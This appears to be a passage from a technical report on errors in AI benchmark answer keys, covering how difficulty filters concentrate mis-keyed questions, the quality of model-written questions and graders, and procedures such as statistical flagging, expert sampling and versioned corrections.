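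They have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions refined with help from research communities. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis now gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10% in its index for comparing models. It warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with its earlier ones, which came from the exam's 2,158 text-only questions.

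Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, groups models by statistical significance instead of ranking them on raw scores. This helps keep readers from overinterpreting small gaps that could be due to chance. It does not correct for wrong entries in the answer key, which can favour the same models on every run.

### How SimpleQA Verified cleaned its parent

Haas and colleagues cleaned SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 simple factual questions with published sources, in several steps that reduced it to 1,000 questions.

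| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Respect websites that restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all three filter models answered correctly | 1,000 |

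They found near-duplicates first by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then by looking for questions that shared many words. Near-duplicates can distort a score even if every answer in the key is right, because the score counts a model's recall of one kind of fact many times.

Haas and colleagues checked the key by comparing each answer with its original sources and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected the answer or the source where they could. They removed numeric questions whose sources differed from the original answer by more than 5%.

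For the remaining numeric questions, Haas and colleagues replaced single values with ranges. The key gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738, for example, but now allows any value from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Cities have no single longitude, so a grader using the old key could mark a good answer wrong. They also corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and replaced or removed bad links, one of which led to an NFT.

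These repairs removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that had reached this stage (12%) and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole set, after a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. Haas and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, but their earlier steps probably also concentrated the errors. When they chose among similar questions, they preferred those on which all three filter models were marked wrong, which is likely to happen when the key itself is wrong.

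### Keeping only the questions that models fail

If test-makers keep only the questions that models fail, a small error rate among the drafts can become a large one. Suppose 3% of 10,000 human-written drafts are mis-keyed, meaning that the key has the wrong answer. Suppose also that models answer 90% of the sound drafts correctly and never match a wrong key. The test-makers would then keep all 300 mis-keyed drafts and 970 sound ones, so about 24% of the final questions would be mis-keyed.

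The models fail 970 of the 9,700 sound drafts and appear to fail all 300 mis-keyed ones. The finished test therefore has 1,270 questions, of which 300, or 24%, have a wrong key. The filter has multiplied the error rate by eight without introducing any new errors.

The effect grows as the models improve, because fewer sound questions survive while the mis-keyed ones remain.

| Models' accuracy on sound drafts | Sound questions kept | Mis-keyed questions kept | Mis-keyed share of the test |
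|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| 90% | 970 | 300 | 24% |
| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% |

With *e*, *a* and *m* again standing for the share of faulty entries, the models' accuracy on sound items and the rate at which they match wrong entries, the mis-keyed share after this filter is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

If the models match half of the wrong entries, the share in the main example drops from 24% to 13%. The filter removes those errors only because the models make them too.

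The same arithmetic suggests how errors could have entered Humanity's Last Exam. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and all of those passed the difficulty test, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 submissions that passed, or 16%. This is only an illustration, because contributors may have tried several versions of one question and reviewers later rejected most submissions.

The scores in *HLE-Verified* provide some evidence that this happened. A difficulty filter removes an easy question if its key is right but keeps it if its key is wrong, so mis-keyed questions should be easier than the rest once corrected. All seven models did score higher on the revised questions than on the revised exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 got 52% against 43%, and Grok 4.1 got 43% against 29%. The repairs may also lean towards models' answers, which could explain the higher scores instead.

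### Keeping only the questions that models get right

Test-makers can instead use models to screen out errors, by discarding every question on which a model's answer differs from the key. With the same 10,000 drafts, a model that is right on 90% of the sound ones keeps 8,730 of them. How many mis-keyed drafts it keeps depends on how often it shares the key-writer's mistakes. The mis-keyed share of the finished test is

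*em* / [*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*].

If the model matches only 10% of the wrong entries, 30 of them remain, and the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%. If it matches half of them, as a model related to the key's author might, 150 remain, and the error rate falls only to 1.7%.

The filter has also removed the 970 sound questions that the model could not answer, so either result is less of an improvement than it looks. Those questions are the most likely to show that another model is better. On the test with 150 wrong entries, a perfect model would match the key on all 8,730 sound questions but not on the wrong entries, and would score 98.3%. The model that did the filtering would score 100% if it repeated its answers, because the test contains only questions on which it agreed with the key.

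Test-makers can avoid both problems by having people reread the questions on which the models disagree with the key, instead of keeping or discarding them automatically. Vendrow and colleagues did this for GSM8K. In the example where models never match a wrong entry, people would reread 1,270 of the 10,000 drafts, including all 300 with errors. If the models match half of the wrong entries, people would reread 1,120 drafts, and 150 of the 300 errors would stay in the key.

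## Trials of questions and answers written by models

People wrote most of the answer keys in the previous section. When models write the questions, the share of faulty items varies widely, and human correction seems to reduce it considerably. An audit of Icelandic tests found that fewer than half of the items in one uncorrected model-written set were valid, while a much larger share was valid in a similar set that people had corrected. Ratings by other models, which some test-makers offer as proof of quality, do not give an error rate and tend to be too generous.

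### From source text to finished question

Jackson and colleagues used a language model to write AA-Omniscience, the large closed-book test described earlier. Their program, a question-generation agent, drafts, revises and filters questions with little human help. It starts from official documentation and well-known publications, in their latest versions where possible, and writes questions that need only a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

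The agent then rewrites or discards drafts that are ambiguous or that make sense only to someone with the source open. One draft was "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", but a reader without the source cannot know which example this means. The agent rewrote it to ask what type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It discarded a question about the Bingham Canyon mine's output at a copper price of 70 cents a pound as ambiguous, and another about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because it tests knowledge of the document rather than Python.

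Next, models from many developers attempt the questions, and the results help to keep the final set difficult. People then review and validate it.

The published method doesn't include an error rate for the finished questions, though Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and wrong ones for version 1.1. Working from a source should keep mistakes rare, because the model can copy an answer instead of recalling it. But a difficulty filter raises the error rate, as the last section showed.

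### How many generated questions are faulty

The Icelandic audit allows a direct comparison of human-made and machine-made tests, because the same people judged both by the same standard. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) sampled items from twelve tests. Three of the researchers labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed, with the last label covering both wrong answers and very poor translations.

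| Test | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted for Iceland | No severely flawed items |
| IcelandicQA | GPT-4o, from Wikipedia, with human corrections | Much better than MultiWikiQA, but with some errors |
| MultiWikiQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro, from Wikipedia, uncorrected | Under 50% valid |
| ARC, version from the company Miðeind | Translation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
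| ARC, version from the leaderboard EuroEval | Translation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | No valid items |

Comparing IcelandicQA with MultiWikiQA comes closest to testing human correction, since models wrote both from Wikipedia. But different models wrote them, so the corrections may not explain all of the difference between them. One MultiWikiQA question asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and doesn't mention a Sigurjón, but the answer key gives Salvör's parents.

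The two versions of ARC, a school science test, show that even one model's translations can vary widely in quality. Human involvement doesn't guarantee quality either. The Belebele paper reports that fluent experts translated its reading test without machine help. Yet few of the Icelandic items were valid, and one item translates the correct answer, the country Turkey, as *kalkúnn*, the bird.

These rates probably overstate the effect on scores. Models can often answer a clumsily worded question correctly, and the labels do not separate bad language from wrong facts. The annotators knew which tests came from machines, and this may have made them stricter. They agreed poorly on MMLU, HellaSwag and EuroEval's ARC, although none of them found a valid HellaSwag item. Icelandic has few speakers and little training text, so models probably write better questions in English.

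An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* that about two-thirds of the English multiple-choice questions generated for two data-science courses did not meet their objectives. They used free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini models in spring 2025. The figure is the instructors' estimate, and it includes questions that were correct but trivial or too easy. The instructors needed five questions for each part of a lecture and usually asked for at least 15, so they would have dropped about two-thirds even if every question had been sound.

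Two studies cited by An and colleagues compared questions written by models with questions written by people. In 2023, Olney had medical experts judge questions on an anatomy and physiology textbook and found no significant difference between the two kinds. In 2025, Witsken and colleagues found that students could not tell which questions a model had written, but scored almost 9% lower on them. Those questions may have been harder, or some may have been faulty.

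These results cannot be compared directly with the error rates of 6% for MMLU and 9% for GSM8K, because the reviewers counted different things as faults.

### Kinds of fault

An and colleagues list twelve kinds of fault. Some, such as options in inconsistent formats, matter more to teachers than to people who test models, but the five below can all distort a model's score. The first four examples come from the data-science courses, and the last is the draft that AA-Omniscience's agent discarded.

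| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | A question about selecting part of a number table, with the right answer missing from the options | Models gain the point only by choosing the key's wrong option |
| Several right answers | The cost function of logistic regression, with both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy" as options | A model can give a right answer and lose the point |
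| Clue in the wording | A question about an engine from the "What is Spark?" section, with the answer "Spark" | Models gain the point without knowing the subject |
| Fact not in the source | A question about arr.rank, which the lectures never mentioned | Nobody can check the key against the source |
| Outdated fact | The date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation | Models with newer information lose the point |

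People make such mistakes too. An and colleagues' introduction includes a sample question about which line of code averages the columns of a table in pandas, a data-analysis library. Two of its four options, data.mean() and data.mean(axis=0), do the same thing.

Clues in the wording raise scores and narrow the gaps between models. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80% of a test and another knows 60%. If a fifth of the questions reveal the answer, the models score 84% and 68%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

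The source material for a question can also be partly a model's guess. For *BioMol-MQA*, Sengupta, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 1,683 questions about drugs, based on a database of interactions, Wikipedia summaries and molecular structures. The database did not describe how the drugs' molecules interact, so the researchers had GPT-4o infer this from the structures. These inferences underlie 699 of the questions (42%), so the answer key for those questions can match the supplied data and still be wrong about the chemistry.

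### What experts find in model-written answers

MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, uses reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. These answers were in regular use before anyone corrected them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 40 answers and found 15 faulty (37.5%). Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better at such problems.

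Serious errors were much rarer in a medical study of answers drawn from patient records. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader flagged 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found clinically significant errors in 48, minor errors in 15 and no errors in the other 15. About 3% of all answers thus had a serious error that the grader caught. The true rate may be higher, because this review could not catch errors that the grader missed. In 35 cases, the model answered a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in an equivalent one.

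Expert review can also expose a mismatch between a question and its key. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models answered exam questions without seeing the options. In 20 answers, the reviewers found a valid alternative interpretation of the question. For example, some questions asked which of the listed statements was incorrect. Without the list, the models supplied false statements of their own, which met the request but could not match the key. Model graders tended to reject such answers. They also tended to accept answers that contained the expected information alongside significant errors, while human reviewers usually rejected those answers.

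*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also reports that a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of an experienced examining committee. Long answers are harder for people to check. Experts who reviewed answers about scientific papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that unnecessary text could obscure the main mistake.

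### What ratings by other models establish

Expert review is slow and expensive, so some test-makers have models rate the questions instead. For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,703 questions about microscope images from 825 scientific papers. In the published examples, each question has six options, and one or more may be right. An advisory model assessed every question and prompted revisions. The only evidence of quality that Xiao and colleagues report is that four models rated 200 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They report no human review.

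| Rater | Rating for answer correctness | Rating for overall quality | Rater's own answers that fully match the key (whole test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.03 | 3.84 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.72 | 4.18 | 65% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.81 | 4.74 | not published |

Xiao and colleagues take the ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality. The ratings show that models from four companies found the questions mostly sensible, but not how many answers are wrong. GPT-5.5's average of 4.03 for answer correctness could mean that it gave nearly every answer a 4, or that it gave 24% of the answers a 1 and the rest a 5. Xiao and colleagues state a combined average of 4.08 across all the ratings, but their table gives about 4.3.

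GPT-5.5 fully matched the key on only 55% of the questions, as the last column of the table shows. It may be right on many of the others, in which case the key has many errors. If the key is right, GPT-5.5 could not fully answer nearly half the test, which makes it a weak judge of the answers. GPT-5.5 may still recognise correct answers that it could not have produced, so its ratings have some value, but only an expert check could show how much.

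Models have given higher ratings than people when both rated the same questions. For BioMol-MQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doctoral student in bioinformatics each rated 100 questions from 0 to 2 on several measures. The student deducted 21 of 200 points when judging whether the answer followed from the supplied data, while Claude deducted 9. When judging whether the question relied on outside information, the student again deducted 21 points and Claude 2. One student is a weak basis for comparison, but all the differences are in the same direction.

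In *ErrEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of generated questions with people's on seven qualities, including clarity and whether the question can be answered. The average correlation was 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a trial on 300 questions, agreement with people rose by 57% when the researchers told the model which faults human annotators had found. These older models could apparently take a fault into account once told about it, but often failed to detect it unaided.

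Human ratings are no more reliable if they measure the wrong thing. Before the Icelandic audit, crowd workers gave a sample of MultiWikiQA's Icelandic questions about 2.68 out of 3, but they were rating only fluency, regardless of whether the question had an answer.

### Grading with right, wrong and missing references

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how the quality of a reference answer affects grading. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected answers. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human annotators judged each reply three times, and the researchers set aside the 14% of replies without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the replies using different kinds of reference answer.

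The study measures agreement between graders and people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure. If a grader and a person agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The figures below cover only the questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference answer | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
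| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the human and verified GPT-4o answers overlap, so a correct model-written reference may be nearly as useful as a human one. A wrong reference was much worse than none. When GPT-4o compared two replies using its own unverified answers, agreement (kappa) was only 0.16 on questions it could not answer. Human-written references restored much of the agreement on those questions. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B, when given human-written references, could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

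Model-written references were more helpful in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where 11 open-weight graders were generally more accurate with references from GPT-4o, and the weaker graders improved most. This is compatible with Krumdick and colleagues' results, because GPT-4o's answers could give weaker graders information they lacked, while a grader that writes its own reference gets no new information. Average agreement between pairs of graders also rose from 76.6% to 81.4%, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy, since graders that share a wrong reference may also agree more often.

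Newer models grade short answers well. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus marked 47.3% of answers correct on questions that called for a number, time, name or set, and fixed matching rules marked 46.8% correct. Free-form answers are harder to grade. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave a student-policy chatbot an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave it 1.24, and their scores agreed little beyond chance (kappa 0.14).

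### Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

In the *Silencer* experiments described earlier, models scored higher on tests they had written, mostly because they repeated the answer key's mistakes. A test can favour its writer even without an answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. When the model that had written the texts also graded the translations, its own came first on average.

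Xu and colleagues measured the bias by comparing each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own test.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts, separate program graded | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Model wrote the texts and graded | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

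A separate grader therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. Part of the remaining bias came from repetition in the texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. The bias was smaller where the texts were more varied, and Gemini showed none on Kurdish. In widely used languages, all three models translate almost perfectly, so the bias is hard to measure. But Xu and colleagues also found the bias in open-ended chatbot tasks.

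A model that writes a test does not always score highest on it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answer key for SPM-Bench but fully matched it on only 53% of questions, and 12 of the 17 models with published results did better. It drew on the papers to write the answers, which may have reduced its own mistakes. It might have scored even lower on a test that another model wrote.

Testers can avoid the most direct bias by leaving the model that wrote the questions out of the comparison. Xu and colleagues consider a leading model's questions reliable for testing open models when the leading model is much better than the models tested. This suits a company choosing among small models. It is harder when testers want to rank the leading models, because those are also the best at writing questions.

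The models that write, check and answer the questions also have to be unrelated to one another. Sengupta and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check GPT-4.1's questions because using one model to write and check them could introduce bias. They then tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself on the questions, along with o4-mini, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4.1. The leaderboard comparisons showed that even a model from an unrelated developer may share many of the question writer's mistakes.

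Testers can instead combine questions from several models. In Yuan and colleagues' proposed procedure, the models pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. The final test takes more questions from models whose own tests give results close to those of the combined test. The procedure reduced the bias almost to zero and raised the average correlation between models' scores on generated tests and on human-written ones from 0.655 to 0.833. These correlations compare scores on whole tests, so individual answers can still be wrong, and the procedure cannot detect a mistake that all the models share.

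## Checking procedures: what each one catches and what it misses

A team can check a model-written test by comparing it with sources, solving the questions again, having other models check it, analyzing it statistically, consulting experts, and collecting public corrections after release. Most of these checks find an error only when someone or something disagrees with the answer key, so a question looks sound if every model accepts its wrong answer. To estimate how many such errors remain, experts have to check a random sample of the questions on which the models and the key agree.

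### Attaching a source passage to every answer

The team can have the model copy out the passage that contains each answer as it writes the question. A person or a second model then checks the answer against the passage. This catches invented answers and takes little work, because the checker reads one passage instead of researching the subject.

It can also catch copying mistakes, if the checker looks at the original. Truong and colleagues found one in ThaiExam, a set of questions from Thai exams. The right answer to a question about the number of nouns in a passage is seven, but the software that read the printed page apparently mistook the Thai numeral ๗ (seven) for ๓ (three), so none of the options is right. Some MMLU questions also lack a right answer, because someone removed it when cutting the original five options to four.

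This check misses some errors. Every question in the biomedical set described at the start came from a named paper, but experts still had to edit the answer key or drop the question in 8% of cases.

A source passage also doesn't protect against errors in the source itself. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants of one question. JudgeBench, a test of model graders, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel's statistical method, explained below, flagged 14% of those questions as suspicious, compared with 5% across all the benchmarks they examined.

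### Solving the question without seeing the key

A wrong answer may mislead a checker who sees it. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, model graders agreed with people less often when they had a wrong reference answer than when they had none. A team can avoid this problem by showing a solver only the question, then comparing the solver's answer with the answer key.

The comparison needs fixed rules. When Zhai and colleagues had models attempt the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they set rules for rounding, format and equivalent wording. Without such rules, "$7.00" and "$7" would count as a disagreement.

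*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a drop of 5 to 18 percentage points in accuracy when model graders had to judge answers without an answer key. A team should therefore hide the key only while checking the key itself, and give it to the grader once the test is in use.

Experts can also check questions by solving them. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, includes a question only if two independent experts both answered it correctly. Land and Bikel's method flagged just 4% of that test's questions. But having two experts each solve 1,000 questions would take 800 hours of work in total, at the 24 minutes per problem that Islam and colleagues' experts needed. Requiring two correct answers also discards sound questions. If each expert independently solves 80% of them, only 64% are kept.

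A solver who shares the key-writer's misconception will give the same wrong answer, so the error stays in the test.

### Screening with models from several families

If several models answer every question on a test, the team can separate the questions where the models agree with the answer key from those where they don't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers reviewed every question for which at most one model gave the keyed answer. They found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. The other questions they reviewed were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

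This screening took almost no extra work, because the models were taking the exams anyway. But if two models had given the same wrong answer as the answer key, the question would have passed.

*MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, uses broader rules. It flags a question if all 12 models fail it, if their majority answer differs from the answer key, or if their answers are widely split. It also flags one if the scoring program can find an answer in fewer than half of the replies. Five models from different developers then check the flagged questions, and people review those the models label faulty. The reviewers confirmed that 1,569 questions were faulty and removed them.

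People in this process review only the questions that the models pass on to them. They never see a flagged question that the five models wrongly clear, or one where the models confidently give the same wrong answer as the answer key. Using models from different families helps only a little, as the experiments on shared errors showed.

### Checking the wording with BenchMarker

Models can also look for defects in how a question is written. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions for three problems:

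- **Contamination.** The toolkit searches the web for the question and its answer, and a model judges whether the results contain the same question. If they do, other models may have memorised it.
- **Shortcuts.** Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess what the question was. The toolkit flags the question if they choose correctly but guess a different question, because the options must then contain a superficial clue.
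- **Writing errors.** Models apply 19 rules from education research. For example, a question should have only one right option, and the wrong options should be plausible.

The researchers compared the toolkit's judgements with human labels. The table gives the best results for a single model.

| Check | Accuracy | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
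| Writing errors | 82% | 0.53 |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look. A program that never reported a writing error would have been right 74% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues then ran the toolkit on 12 benchmarks. Ten models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more writing errors and 83% of the others. Removing the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less.

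Repairs can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by models to make MMLU harder. According to the toolkit, the share of questions with a right option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. One question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but another option, "does not change", means the same thing. When Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite faulty questions from TruthfulQA, the share with two or more writing errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. A team should therefore repeat its checks after every repair.

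Checking for writing errors takes 19 model calls per question, or 19,000 for a test of 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its judgments match people's only slightly less often.

Because the toolkit's judges make mistakes, Balepur and colleagues advise against relying on it alone to find and fix errors, especially without human review. Most of the 19 rules cover how a question is written, so a clearly written question with a wrong answer key can pass.

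### Flagging odd patterns of answers

After many models have taken a test, statistics can reveal suspicious questions, because strong models should do better than weak ones on almost every question. Suppose four of the five strongest models and two of the five weakest answer a question correctly. The correlation between being a strong model and being marked correct is 0.41. If the answer key is wrong, the five strong models may all give the true answer and be marked wrong, while two weak models match the key by luck. The correlation is then −0.50.

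In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong and colleagues use three signals of this kind:

- The item-total correlation compares the models' results on a question with their total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the question with every other question. It treats each right or wrong result as a sign of an underlying skill that varies continuously.
- The scalability coefficient measures whether the question's links with the rest of the test are stronger than chance would produce.

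All three should be positive if a model's total score sums up its ability, because the chance of a right answer then rises with ability on every question, so results on any two questions tend to rise together. This assumption can fail if a test measures several skills.

Experts reviewed the 50 questions that Truong and colleagues' method rated most suspicious on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of those questions were faulty. On GSM8K, the method led an expert to 16 faults that Vendrow and colleagues' earlier revision had missed, although Truong and colleagues defined faults more broadly. Each of the method's signals missed some faulty questions that the others caught.

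The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Public leaderboards have enough answers for established tests, but a team checking a new test would have to run all those models itself.

Land and Bikel fit a curve to each question instead. If θ is a model's ability, the chance that it matches the key is

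*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the answer key at rate *c* and the strongest at rate *d*. Land and Bikel fit the curve once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. If the curve with *d* set to 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, and they flag the question.

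The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. That amounts to about 710 faulty questions flagged and 550 missed, so the method found about 56% of the faults. The true share may be lower, because GPT-5.4 labelled the faulty questions after reading other models' judgements and could have missed mistakes that models share.

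Of the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's method ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. A simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

Neither method can find a wrong answer key if every model gives that same wrong answer, because the question then looks easy. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions before fitting the curves because all the models except the reward models had given the same answer. The curves can also flag a sound question if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore use the flags to decide which questions people should review, not to change the key automatically.

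### A model as the first reviewer

A model can make this human review faster. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with the answer key and several models' replies. o1 decided whether each question was valid and, if not, named the type of fault and explained its decision.

The researchers report a precision of 98%, which would mean that 98% of the questions o1 called invalid really were. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, but 93.3% of those had grading faults, where the scoring program rejected a correct reply because of its format, such as "15.0" instead of "15". Only about one question had a wrong answer key, and one was ambiguous. The result is good evidence that a model can recognise equivalent answers, but little evidence of whether it can find wrong answer keys.

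The 98% precision figure is also puzzling. If o1 had found all 30 faults, its precision would have been 97% with one false alarm and 100% with none. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. Truong and colleagues do not report how many faults it missed.

### Expert decisions on disputed questions

Experts can consult sources and settle questions that models cannot, but one expert is often not enough. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares annotators' unanimous labels of errors in medical text with larger sets that include decisions by medical experts or fact checkers. Individual annotators missed many errors, whether experts or fact checkers made the final decisions. Judged against only the unanimous labels, a model that searched for errors would have seemed to raise far too many false alarms.

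This adjudication could also miss errors because the model's own judgements helped determine which cases the adjudicators saw. A different detector might find errors that are still unlabelled.

Experts also need to be able to leave a question undecided. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their undecided questions from Humanity's Last Exam with the source of the doubt and the kind of expertise needed to resolve it.

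### An audit of 1,000 generated questions

Suppose a model has written 1,000 questions, and a panel of other models agrees with the answer key on 700 of them. Experts check all 300 disputed questions and a random sample of 150 from the other 700. They find 60 errors among the disputed questions and 3 in the sample.

| Group | Questions | Checked | Errors found | Errors expected in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
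| Models dispute the key | 300 | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Models agree with the key | 700 | 150 | 3 | about 11 |

Three errors in 150 is 2%, so the experts should expect about 11 errors among the 550 unchecked questions. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so there could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 31 errors.

If the experts had checked only the disputed questions, they would have corrected 60 errors but could not have estimated how many remained, because the 20% error rate among disputed questions can't be applied to the agreed ones. The sample also suggests that the models, used as a screen, exposed about 60 of 74 errors, or 81%, but the figure is only 64% if 31 errors remain.

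The sample has to be random. Experts will probably overestimate the group's error rate if they choose the questions that look most doubtful, and underestimate it if they choose the ones that are easiest to check.

The remaining errors also favour the models on the panel, because those models give the same wrong answers. With 31 errors left, a perfect model would score 96.9%, while a panel model that answers 97% of the other questions correctly would score 97.1%.

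A sample with no errors does not prove that the rest are correct. If 1% of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none still allows an error rate of about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible. A sample of 100 questions with no errors allows a rate of about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no errors.

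This assumes that the experts notice every error in the questions they check. If they notice only 70%, the 3 errors they found suggest a true rate of 2.9%, or about 16 errors among the unchecked questions, and some missed errors would remain in the checked ones.

Checking 450 questions at 24 minutes each takes 180 hours, compared with 400 hours for the whole test. If that is still too long, the team should shorten the test rather than skip the sample of agreed questions.

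### Corrections after release

Users will find errors that the team missed, so a release needs a public place to report them and someone qualified to decide each case. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering every version of an evaluation. In its example, the first number changes for a major redesign, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Even a bug fix to the answer key can change scores, so reported results should include the exact version number.

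Corrections to a test do not automatically reach copies of it. Land and Bikel published their flagged questions so that other benchmark makers could check them. Their calculation can also be run again as new models take the tests, without repeating the old runs.

Public reports are probably a biased sample of the errors. A developer has a reason to investigate when its model loses a point, but less reason when the model gains one by matching a wrong answer. Errors that models share may therefore go uncorrected the longest.

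Publishing the questions also lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. NIST (2026) has launched a programme that avoids this by testing models on data their developers cannot see. But outsiders cannot correct the questions in a secret test, so the organisation that holds it has to pay for more of the checking itself.

### How much checking different uses need

A mistake in a practice question misleads a learner, but no important decision depends on it. It may be enough to put a source passage beside each answer, screen the questions with one or two other models, and check a random sample of about 100. The passage also lets learners check a doubtful answer themselves.

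**Ranking models.** The number of remaining errors must be small compared with the gaps between the models' scores. Correcting one answer in a 1,000-question test can change the gap between two models by up to 0.2 points. In the worst case, the 11 errors expected in the audit could change it by 2.2 points, and 31 errors could change it by 6.2. The real effect would usually be smaller because both models would match some of the same errors. Even so, a half-point lead is too small to declare a winner. A team should also avoid ranking the models that wrote or screened the questions.

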